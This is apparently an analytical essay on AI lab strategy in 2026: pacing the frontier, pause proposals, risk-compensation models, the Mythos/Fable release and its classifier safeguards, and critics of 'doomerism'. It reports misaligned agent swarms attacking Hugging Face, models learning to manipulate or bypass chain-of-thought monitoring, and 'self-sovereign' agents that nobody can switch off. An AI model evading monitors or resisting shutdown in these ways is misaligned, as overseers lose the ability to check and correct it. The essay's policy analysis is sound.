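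By June, Amodei thought there was enough evidence to go beyond transparency rules. *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that Anthropic had concentrated on transparency because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, and a detailed law might have missed them. Amodei now believed that Claude Mythos had proved AI models to be tools of national strategic importance, and he wanted the United States to regulate them as it regulates aeroplanes. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain size for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block a model that failed. He added that stricter rules might follow if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

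Testing rules of this kind do not limit how fast a lab improves its models. In September Amodei concluded that the pace itself had to slow. One reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do together. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He offers no calculation to support this forecast.

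He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators continuing access so that they can check its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of agreement would need government support, because competing companies may not legally be able to make them alone.
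3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei was fairly consistent over these nine months. In January he said what would change his mind, and he changed it when he thought those things had happened. His case for staying at the frontier still holds, since he wants everyone to slow down together without anyone dropping out. He writes that a coordinated plan would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

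That promise attracts suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race he wants to slow. It had also made a profit two quarters in a row. A rule that holds every company in its current position can benefit the leader, but a rule that binds only the most capable models can hurt the leader by letting others catch up. Altman also welcomed the plan, although Karpf thinks Anthropic is beating OpenAI. Amodei's commercial interest is a reason to look closely at how any limit would work, but it does not show that the limit is a bad idea.

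### Why he opposed slowing down in 2023

In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the largest AI models. Amodei still thinks the idea "made little sense back then", because labs would not have known what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking, so researchers could not yet study those problems properly.

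Suppose models become advanced enough for useful alignment research in year 3 and dangerous in year 6, which leaves three years for that research. A one-year pause in year 1 delays both events, so researchers still get three years. A one-year pause in year 4 delays only the danger, so they get four years. If making AI safe depends on research on advanced models, a lab should save its pause until it has models advanced enough for that research.

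However, laws and institutions also take time to develop, and a slowdown in any year would provide some. In the June essay, Amodei complained that Congress could take several years to act and that early policy was at least a year out of step with AI. A slowdown in 2023 would have narrowed that gap, even if researchers had learned nothing about alignment from it. He might reply that politicians would have wasted the time, since in those years he found it hard to persuade most of them that AI was anything special. That is plausible, but it is a different argument from the one about bacteria, and it depends on how politicians would have reacted to companies stopping.

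People also disagree about how much time is enough now. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, if labs spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks a slowdown within the United States would probably not be enough.

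### A worked example

Whether a careful lab makes the world safer by taking part depends on quantities that nobody knows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that powerful AI carries a 20% chance of catastrophe if it comes from other labs and a 10% chance if it comes from a careful lab. Suppose also that the careful lab has a 30% chance of building it first, and that whichever lab does so determines the outcome.

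If the careful lab stays out, the risk is 20%. If it enters, the risk is 0.3 × 10% plus 0.7 × 20%, or 17%. Entering lowers the risk by 3 percentage points, as long as it changes nothing else. But a strong new competitor makes everyone hurry. If that adds 2 points to the total risk, entering still makes the world slightly safer, but if it adds 4, entering makes the world less safe.

The reduction in risk equals the careful lab's chance of arriving first multiplied by the difference between its rivals' risk and its own. The table changes one assumption at a time. The last column shows how much risk extra race pressure can add before the lab's entry does more harm than good.

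| Change to the example | Risk if the lab stays out | Risk if it enters | Room for race pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 17% | 3 points |
| The careful lab has only a 10% chance of arriving first | 20% | 19% | 1 point |
| The careful lab's own risk is 18% | 20% | 19.4% | 0.6 points |
| Rivals copy its practices, which cuts their risk to 17% | 20% | 14.9% | 5.1 points |
| Staying out has a one-in-five chance of prompting a joint slowdown that halves the risk | 18% | 17% | 1 point |

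People dispute all of these inputs. A lab can raise its chance of arriving first by moving faster, but this also puts more pressure on its rivals, so the two tend to rise together. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic has sped up the field. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds it up, but doesn't say by how much.

The careful lab's own risk is the easiest number to underestimate, because the lab's staff have a strong motive to believe that they are much safer than their competitors. The experiments on bargaining and auditing suggest that they would believe this sincerely. In the example, most of the benefit disappears if the lab's risk is 8 points higher than estimated.

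The row in which rivals copy the lab's practices is the most favourable to Amodei, because there a careful lab can help even if it has no chance of winning. Lowering every rival's risk from 20% to 17% would by itself reduce the overall risk by 3 percentage points, as much as the lab's entry does in the original example.

The example also assumes that the first lab to build powerful AI determines the outcome. Suppose one careless lab and one careful lab both build it, a few months apart, and each system has its own independent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that both turn out well is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, so the careful lab has raised the total risk from 20% to 28% by adding a second system. It can avoid this only if its AI somehow protects people from the other lab's. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly. CA23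 attributes a more drastic hope to Anthropic, that the winner will perform a "pivotal act", a single step that ends the danger from everyone else. Either way, the argument has to include what happens after the careful lab builds its AI.

### An argument open to every lab

Any lab can make the same calculation. If five labs each estimate their own risk at 10% and every other lab's at 20%, all five will conclude that the world is safer with them in the race. At most one of them can be right about the risks, and each adds to the pressure on the others. The industry's history looks similar, as people have repeatedly founded new labs because they distrusted earlier ones.

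Buterin compares Alexander's fallback plan with a technology entrepreneur's openly nationalistic call for America to win. He finds Alexander's version far more thoughtful, but thinks the two "amount to basically the exact same thing". In both, the people who consider themselves good build dangerous AI quickly so that bad people cannot build it first. Alexander once argued that people should settle disputes with methods that favour whoever is right, such as logical debate, and avoid methods like violence that work equally well for everyone. Buterin objects that building AI faster fails this test, because it works for anyone who has the chips and the talent.

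Buterin's objection shows that a lab's own opinion of its carefulness should count for very little, but not that all labs are equally careful. Every lab can claim to be more careful than its rivals, and the claim may still be true of some of them. Similarly, everyone leaving a party can claim to be the safest driver, but it still matters who is sober, and a breath test is a better way to find out than asking them.

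Alexander's reply to Buterin relies on analogies, which Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Alexander argues that war is evil, but nobody should ask Ukraine to surrender or its soldiers to desert. He also argues that nuclear weapons are terrible, but a country should not give up its own while its enemies keep theirs. Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, responds with his own analogies. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are preparing to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stopped the cartels, would reward the citizens or arrest them too.

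The analogies differ in whether anyone has the power to stop both parties. Ukraine has no higher authority to turn to, whereas the Mexican government in Pace's analogy can make arrests. If no government will restrain the labs, Alexander's comparison is closer, and it may be better for the careful lab to win. But if governments could restrain them all, a careful lab that races is one more company they have to stop. Amodei seems to want both government restraint and a win for the careful lab, since he asks governments to limit the race while Anthropic keeps competing. That position is coherent as long as the limits do not yet exist, but it is harder to defend if Anthropic's success is one reason they do not.

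### Whether rivals would carry on

The belief that others will go ahead anyway can be partly self-fulfilling. Three labs might all prefer to stop, but each continues because it expects the other two to continue. Each then sees the others continue and takes this as confirmation. None of them learns that it was wrong about the others, because it would have to stop first to find out.

The response to Amodei's September essay was a small test of the belief that rivals will race whatever one lab does. Elon Musk welcomed the essay within days, as Altman had. Agreeing with it didn't commit them to anything, and OpenAI was already training a stronger model. Still, they were more open to a slowdown than a lab with that belief would have expected.

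A frontier lab could run a better test, which the AI safety researcher Irving (2026) suggests in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. The lab would announce that it had stopped training more capable models, define the pause in whatever way suited its own teams, and move the affected staff to alignment and products. If no other lab followed, it would start training again. Irving was replying to Alexander, who had criticised the view that labs should stop unilaterally and raise awareness, whether or not others stop. Much of that criticism doesn't apply to a pause that ends if rivals ignore it.

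Alexander and Irving also disagree about whether it is easier to get a lab to agree to pause if others do than to get it to pause first. Irving doubts that it is, because a lab that has made a conditional promise must later decide whether its rivals have met the condition. The evidence will be ambiguous, and companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence.

Decker argues that if the leaders paused at all, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would then take more risks. This is a strong objection to a careful lab leaving the frontier for good. It is weaker against a pause of a few weeks, though even that could lose the lab first place if its lead is as short as CA23 believes. How much that matters depends on why the lab wanted to be first. Alexander's fallback plan fails if the lab loses the lead, whereas in Amodei's race to the top the lab would lose only some of its influence.

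In November, Anthropic took one step alone. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei thinks the law should require 60 to 90 days at first. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer almost absurd. He calculates that if it takes six more generations of models to reach the point of no return, the waiting periods add up to 84 days. Even that figure is generous because it assumes no progress during the waits, when Anthropic's staff could carry on with older models. He objects most to the gap between 14 days and 90. He holds that a company that might be on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay, whatever its competitors do.

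Amodei could answer that a longer wait would only hand the lead to OpenAI. But Häggström would reject the sum in the worked example even if it came out in Anthropic's favour, because he thinks nobody may take part in building something that is likely to kill everyone. Other critics of the labs do not go that far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts as Alexander's strongest point that a worldwide pause probably won't happen and that it makes sense to prepare for its failure. But he thinks that reasonable calls for labs to stop and for staff to resign would probably do more good than harm, even if the race continues.

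### Whether anyone is careful enough

The argument fails if a lab's care does little to reduce the risk. In January Amodei dismissed the most pessimistic theory of AI, which holds that training will inevitably lead powerful systems to seek power over people. He wrote that it "mistakes a vague conceptual argument" for proof and rests on the hidden assumption that AI pursues a single narrow goal with total consistency. His own researchers had found models to be much stranger and more varied. But he accepted a more moderate worry, that models behave unpredictably and some of that behaviour could be persistent and destructive.

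A commenter on *on the adolescence of technology*, a LessWrong response to the essay, objected that pessimists had argued for this supposed assumption carefully and at length. A system can have complicated motives and still behave as single-mindedly as a ruthless person. Amodei's use of "doomerism" was a problem for a similar reason. He used it partly to criticize people who treat AI risk in a "quasi-religious way", but he also applied it to those who think that disaster is the natural result of training powerful AI. That view could be correct even though some people hold it unreasonably.

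Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if Amodei believes in "operational excellence", the idea that competent work and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz agrees that this is largely true of today's systems but doubts it will be true of superintelligence, and he complains that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that a company can be "the best given the alternatives" and still fall short of what the situation requires. In the worked example, 18% is better than 20%, but few people would accept either if they had a third choice.

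The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the problem for more than two decades, goes further. Two of its leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, believe that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely with anything like current methods, so no lab counts as a careful builder. Suppose the risk is 95% if a careless lab builds it and 94% if a careful one does. A careful lab with a 30% chance of building it first then lowers the risk by 0.3 percentage points, which almost any extra race pressure would cancel out.

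Soares is less certain about the ethics. Writing as So8res in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), he says he is not confident whether it is moral to build such a technology because one can do it more safely than the competition. But he argues that anyone who takes on the task has an even greater duty to "change the circumstances" that seem to make it necessary. By that standard, the September essay and the proposals for binding law count in Amodei's favour. Soares thinks Anthropic should do much more, and much more openly. He complains that when a television interviewer asked in September whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject, and the closest he came to an answer was saying that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

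Nobody can prove MIRI's pessimism right or wrong, because nobody has built a superintelligence. The unpredictability that Amodei describes is equal reason to doubt confident predictions of doom and to doubt that careful training will work. Hubinger admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, so any particular figure for the careful lab's risk is hard to defend. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders would find that promise easier to trust if they knew in advance what evidence would trigger it.

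## The argument that warning about risk allows faster deployment

Warnings about AI risk may speed up deployment rather than stop it. Some supporters of AI believe that labs can release powerful systems sooner if they find the dangers early and guard against them. Many of the labs' opponents also think warnings speed up deployment, but because they advertise how powerful the products are. Even if both groups are right, the world might end up no safer.

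Warning people about a danger is different from adding a safeguard, which changes what a system will do or who can use it. There is fairly good evidence that safeguards speed up releases, but much less that warnings do.

### Avoiding the accident that would bring a ban

Someone who wants AI to advance quickly has a selfish reason to prevent accidents, because a disaster could turn governments against the whole technology. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, comes close to making this argument. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) wants people to have broad access to AI and worries about governments or companies controlling too much of it. He still accepts that "a small but serious category of risks" calls for collective action, which he wants to keep "as narrow and modest as possible". He cites the attack on Hugging Face as a reason to take seriously risks that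 don't start with malicious people.

In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball predicts that "self-sovereign" agents will soon exist. These would pay for their own computing power and run in so many places that nobody could switch them off. He expects policymakers to be strongly tempted to ban them. He thinks a full ban would mostly be a mistake because it would shut law-abiding agents out of legitimate work and push them towards crime, much as the War on Drugs made the drug trade worse. He would rather give every agent a permanent identifier, so people could trace what it had done and freeze its assets if it broke the law.

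Ball stops short of saying that one accident would bring a ban. Anthropic came closer to that claim in October 2024, arguing in *The case for targeted regulation* that delaying sensible rules could lead to "knee-jerk" ones that hold back progress without preventing harm.

The historical evidence for this prediction is mixed. American utilities ordered almost no new nuclear reactors for decades after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, but orders had already collapsed in the mid-1970s as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed. Self-driving cars are a closer comparison. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another vehicle knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, partly because officials believed the company had misled them, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi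 business about a year later. Cruise's rival Waymo kept operating in the city. The July intrusion didn't lead to a ban on anyone, and two months later Trump was calling the alarm a hoax, though a much worse accident might bring a different response.

The incentive is also weaker than it looks, because a ban would affect every lab while each lab controls only its own accidents. Suppose a ban would cost each of five labs $10 billion, and one lab could lower the chance of a ban by 1 percentage point by spending $150 million. That lab's expected saving is only $100 million, so it doesn't spend the money, even though the expected saving across all five labs is $500 million. Even an enthusiast therefore has a reason to support some rules, because they would make rivals spend the money too.

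### Monitoring as a bottleneck

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a more technical reason why safety and speed might go together. He expects general progress in AI to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". If so, a lab that invents a better way to monitor its models can build stronger ones sooner.

OpenAI's main method is to look for bad intentions in the chain of thought, the reasoning its models write out when they work through hard problems before answering. In training, the company rewards good results but tries not to reward or penalise this reasoning, so a model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of it. Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, which OpenAI often does have to reward or penalise. They have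 also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down.

He gives two examples of safety research and general progress helping each other. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is an alignment method that was also key to the first AI assistants. Researchers could start monitoring chains of thought only once models had learned to reason in writing.

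Pachocki thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI, for instance by securing computer systems before attackers get in. But he doesn't conclude that labs should race. He rejects using this argument as "an excuse for recklessness", and writes that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. He wants safety frameworks to become binding conditions for further development, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

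Unlike a chip shortage, low confidence in monitoring slows a lab down only if the lab decides to wait, so Pachocki's forecast is partly a promise about how OpenAI will behave. In September, something else, perhaps chips or ideas, was still limiting OpenAI's pace. If monitoring had already been the bottleneck, OpenAI should have been slowing down as its monitoring got worse. It had paused some development over the summer, but by the time Pachocki's essay appeared it was training a model stronger than GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, points out that on the day Pachocki published the essay, OpenAI also reported that AI agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. Pachocki writes that OpenAI puts less effort into mathematics than it could because recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research feel more urgent.

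His description of the bottleneck as confidence also matters, because a lab can become more confident for different reasons. Its monitors may have improved, or its staff may want to release a model and so read weak evidence generously, as the students in the bargaining experiments did. Either would remove the bottleneck, but only better monitors would make the next model safer.

### From Claude Mythos to Claude Fable

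Anthropic's Mythos models are the best-documented case of a lab warning about a system and then releasing something similar. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a data leak in March first revealed that the company had a new and more powerful kind of model. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to a consortium called Project Glasswing, whose members could use it to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Members included Apple, Google, Microsoft and more than 40 smaller or less prominent organisations. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Anthropic also published a 244-page description of the model, which it had never done before for a model it wasn't selling.

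Anthropic was already planning a wider release of models like Mythos Preview. In an announcement that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog that week, it said it had no plans to make Mythos Preview itself generally available, but its "eventual goal" was to let users "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale". It first needed safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test them on a less capable Opus model. Willison thought the security risks were credible and the delay was a reasonable trade-off.

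On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Glasswing members got the same underlying model, with some safeguards removed, as Claude Mythos 5. The underlying model was about as capable as Mythos Preview or somewhat more so. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly Anthropic had moved on from its belief that no existing safeguards were good enough.

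The main new safeguards were classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, they flag requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests instead, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A public contest with more than 1,000 hours of testing found no universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that gets past the safeguards whatever the request. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic also began keeping all users' traffic for 30 days to study attacks.

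Anthropic says it used these safeguards to save time. It wanted to release the model "both safely and quickly", so it set the classifiers to flag too much and had Opus 4.8 answer most biology and chemistry questions, including harmless ones. A crude filter takes less time to build than a precise one. This is good evidence that safeguards can allow an earlier release.

The release of Mythos does not clearly show that Anthropic's warning allowed faster deployment. A lab with no worries about the model might have released it in April, in which case Anthropic's caution delayed the public release by nine weeks. Anthropic was fast only compared with a lab that would have withheld the model for much longer. Commercial pressure could also explain the timing. Nolan notes that Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public just over a week before the release. Dianne Penn, a head of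 product at the company, told Nolan that the release was "very much due to us feeling more confident" about the guardrails. Both explanations may be right, because a company preparing to sell shares has a strong motive to build the safeguards it needs, and also to decide that they are good enough.

The classifiers address misuse by people far more than loss of control. Passing a hacker's question to a weaker model does little to stop the stronger one from doing something nobody asked for. To check for that kind of behavior, Anthropic relied largely on an automated assessment, in which Mythos 5 misbehaved rarely, at about the same rate as Opus 4.8. A release like this is therefore weaker evidence on whether better alignment lets labs go faster.

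Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Willison (2026), who called the order "nuts". The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that officials were worried about a possible jailbreak, which Anthropic described as narrow. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the government let some organisations use Mythos 5 again on 27 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after weeks of talks about preventing misuse. Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

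This is evidence against the claim that warnings only make a release easier. The jailbreak might have alarmed officials without any warnings, but Anthropic had spent two months telling them how much damage such a model could do.

### Spending safety on speed

Even when safeguards allow faster deployment, they may not reduce total risk. People often respond to safer equipment by using it more dangerously, which economists call risk compensation. In the best-known study, Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving less carefully.

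*Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, models a single AI lab. Other people do an amount of safety work, S, and the lab then decides how capable a system to deploy, C. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e<sup>−C/S</sup>, which falls with capability and rises with safety work. If there is no catastrophe, the lab gets a benefit of C + k, where k is the value it places on life without the system. If there is one, it gets nothing. The lab does best on average by choosing C = S − k, or by deploying nothing if S is smaller than k. Once S exceeds k, each extra unit of safety work therefore leads the lab to add a unit of capability.

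The table uses invented numbers. It sets k at 10 and assumes that the lab has nothing to gain from capability above 30.

| Safety work (S) | Capability the lab chooses (C) | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 10 | 61% |
| 40 | 30 | 47% |
| 80 | 30 | 69% |
| 160 | 30 | 83% |

Safety work makes things worse at first, because it persuades the lab to deploy a system it would otherwise have held back. It helps only after the lab has all the capability it wants. Aircraft had a similar history. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, so there would be fewer crashes. Now that planes are widely used, making them safer saves lives, because airlines would gain little by flying more recklessly in response.

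The result holds only if fear of catastrophe was already slowing the lab down. One commenter objected that AI developers show little such restraint, and that a lab already going as fast as it can can't use extra safety to speed up. The post's author mostly agreed about the present but expected restraint to matter more as systems became more dangerous. In an early example, Anthropic held Mythos back out of caution, developed safeguards and then released a model of the same class. This is the order of events the theory predicts, though outsiders can't tell whether total risk went up or down.

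Competition gives labs another reason to use up any safety gain by taking more risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to be the first to use a risky technology, such as an AI weapon. Each can wait and learn more, use a modest version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

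In one of the examples that Stafford and colleagues calculate, one state is ahead and the two are not very hostile. What they do depends on how likely the most powerful version is to cause a disaster each time a state uses it:

- Above about 20%, both states wait. If the one behind catches up, they use modest versions.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the state behind still waits, while the leader uses a modest version.
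- Below about 17%, both use the most powerful version they have.

Safety researchers who cut that risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would then use the most powerful version. Bitter enemies run more risk in total, but making that version safer is more likely to help in their case, because they are willing to use it even when it is very dangerous.

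These players are states, though Stafford and colleagues see similar pressures between technology companies. A lab's equivalent of hostility is how bad it thinks a rival's victory would be. If labs are already racing as fast as they can, safety research clearly helps. The problem arises if they start to hold back, as Pachocki and Amodei want, and then treat each new safeguard as permission to speed up.

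A binding safety standard could have the same flaw if it limited only the risk from each model. Suppose the law lets labs build any model with no more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Better monitoring helps them meet that standard sooner, so they build ten generations of models in the time that five would have taken. If each carries the full 1% risk, the chance of a catastrophe over that time rises from about 5% to nearly 10%, even though every model met the standard. Limiting the pace of development as well would stop labs from using safety gains to build more models in the same time.

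### Warnings as advertising

The hostile version of the argument does not depend on safeguards, because a company that calls its product too dangerous to release also tells customers and investors how powerful the product is. The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026) reports that critics see Amodei's predictions as a way to gain influence. Huang, the Nvidia chief executive, accused bosses who make sweeping claims about job losses of having a "God complex". Some critics also say that labs want regulation that would shut out their competitors.

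If labs warn in order to sell, one would expect them to warn most when they have something to sell, and to emphasize the power of their systems more than their own failure to control them. Mythos fits this quite well. Anthropic announced that the model was exceptionally good at finding security flaws, and two months later it sold a model of the same class at twice the price of Opus 4.8. But a more capable model would probably have cost more even without a warning, and Fable 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

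Other evidence does not fit this argument well. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". When he addressed Congress in 2023, with a successful product on the market, he listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity, but not the threat to humanity's existence. Yudkowsky and Soares draw this contrast in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on their book's website, and argue that the labs routinely play down the danger. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI*, Altman told Bloomberg shortly before Pachocki's essay appeared that the industry had not done enough to explain AI's benefits. It would be odd for him to complain about this if he thought fear helped sell AI.

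Ball has also found that warning about risk can reduce a person's influence. He writes that in 2024 and 2025 it was practically impossible to acknowledge a serious risk from AI without people calling you a "doomer", and he admits that he toned down his own writing because of this. He expected readers to dismiss his essay on self-sovereign agents as hype from labs that want to shut down open-weight AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. He answered that such agents will exist whatever governments do, so banning open models would not help, an argument that a lobbyist for a ban would be unlikely to make.

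In a Bloomberg interview in June, Amodei answered the charge that his warnings are marketing. He said that he talks in every interview about ways to deal with the risks, such as tax policy and new kinds of jobs, but that social media users see only "three second clips". He said his message was that "no doom is coming", but that people should see the changes ahead. This is a fair reply to the complaint that he offers only alarm. The alarm could still benefit his company commercially, though, since a company can advertise its remedies too. His reply is also mostly about jobs, so it largely fails to address the charge about loss of control.

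Coxon is a harder case for the sceptics, more because he gave up unvested Anthropic shares when he resigned than because of anything he said about marketing. His remaining OpenAI shares might rise in value from talk of superintelligence, but they might also fall if governments followed his advice and restricted the labs.

The charge that warnings serve as marketing is more convincing for some warnings than others. A lab that warns its model is extremely good at hacking is describing a skill that security companies will pay for. The charge is less convincing when Pachocki writes that OpenAI's main tool for monitoring its models is becoming less reliable, because he is describing a defect, though investors may still conclude only that the models are clever.

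Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people's motives for warning about AI don't determine whether it is dangerous, since a warning may be true or false whether or not it is profitable. Motives don't determine whether warnings speed up AI either, since even a sincere warning could attract investment that pays for more chips. It is hard to know how much money warnings have brought in, because the labs' products and sales would have attracted investors anyway.

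### Warnings as inspiration

Some of the people who warned earliest about AI may have helped start the race to build it. In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed saying this because Yudkowsky is one of his fiercest critics, but other evidence also suggests that warnings contributed to the race. Elon Musk publicly recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book-length warning about AI, in the year before he co-founded OpenAI.

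Yudkowsky and Soares write that they told Altman and Musk beforehand that starting OpenAI seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also advised Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his push to make AI systems ever larger. All three seem to have accepted that AI could become immensely powerful but rejected the conclusion that they should stay away from it.

Some kind of race was likely even without the warnings. In 2012 a neural network running on graphics chips won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and large companies began hiring people who knew how to build one. Facebook set up an AI laboratory in 2013 under Yann LeCun, who has never believed that AI threatens human survival. Google bought DeepMind the next year.

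Warnings about AI risk plausibly affected which companies joined the AI race and how soon it began. Without them, OpenAI and its offshoot Anthropic might not exist. Google had done much of the research behind modern chatbots but hurried to release one only after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. People who feared a race probably made it start earlier by helping to create OpenAI.

Investors are now betting on the recursive self-improvement that Pachocki warns about. Insurance Journal reports that Inherent, a start-up founded by former DeepMind researchers, has raised $50 million, and that another, Recursive Superintelligence, has raised $650 million. Both deals seem to predate his essay, so it probably didn't prompt them, but years of similar predictions may have helped attract the money.

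## The critics who call the warnings doomerism

Critics who dismiss the labs' warnings as doomerism usually make at least one of four complaints: the warnings are false because catastrophe is so unlikely, they do harm by frightening people, they help big labs get rules that suit them, or slowing down would hand China the lead in AI. Each complaint needs its own answer, because a warning can be accurate and still lead to a bad law, or be false even when the person giving it has nothing to gain. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made versions of all four in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent relies mainly on the argument about China and doesn't deny that AI could go badly wrong.

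### What the word means

In the 2000s, "doomers" were people on internet forums who expected oil shortages to bring down industrial society. The climate scientist Michael Mann used a similar word, "doomism", in *The New Climate War* (2021), for the belief that it is too late to prevent catastrophic warming. He objected to it because people who think disaster is certain stop trying to prevent it. By 2023, people who wanted to build AI as fast as possible were calling their opponents doomers, usually with the opposite complaint, that the doomers wanted to do far too much about the danger.

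In January Amodei used the word against people more pessimistic than he was. Six months later, *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, applied it to his own company. Jon Decker, who wrote the piece and runs the advocacy group American Commitment, compares Amodei to the boy who cried wolf. Mann's meaning doesn't fit Amodei, since someone who thought disaster was certain would have little reason to campaign for testing laws. Decker objects mainly that Anthropic invited the government to intervene. The label can therefore refer to despair, a high estimate of the risk or support for regulation, and many people hold one of these views without the other two.

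### Whether the danger is real

On 14 September, President Trump telephoned Huang while Huang was on stage at the All-In Summit, a conference linked to a podcast hosted by technology investors. Huang put the call on speaker. Scribner (2026), in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, reported that Trump said AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". Trump gave no evidence. He also called for caution, which is hard to reconcile with his claim of a hoax. According to Hwang (2026) of the Korean news site iNews24, he said that the country had to be very careful and deal with AI wisely, though without stopping the industry.

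Huang has offered more of an argument. When the podcaster Ezra Klein asked him about the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse, Huang said the estimate was "not grounded on science" and that the doomers' track record was "literally horrible". Scribner (2026) points out in *Enough predictions* that Hinton himself had called such estimates a "wild guess" the month before.

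The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best case for Huang's first point in 2024. An insurer can estimate fire risk from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from well-tested physics. We have neither kind of evidence for AI catastrophe, so any figure for it looks more precise than it is. Estimates also differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the typical AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The typical "superforecaster", someone with an unusually good record on short-term questions, put it at 0.38%, and months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

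The superforecasters' record is some reason to prefer the lower figure. But most of them badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Their typical forecast for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and it happened in 2025. They may have doubted the risk of extinction partly because they expected slow progress.

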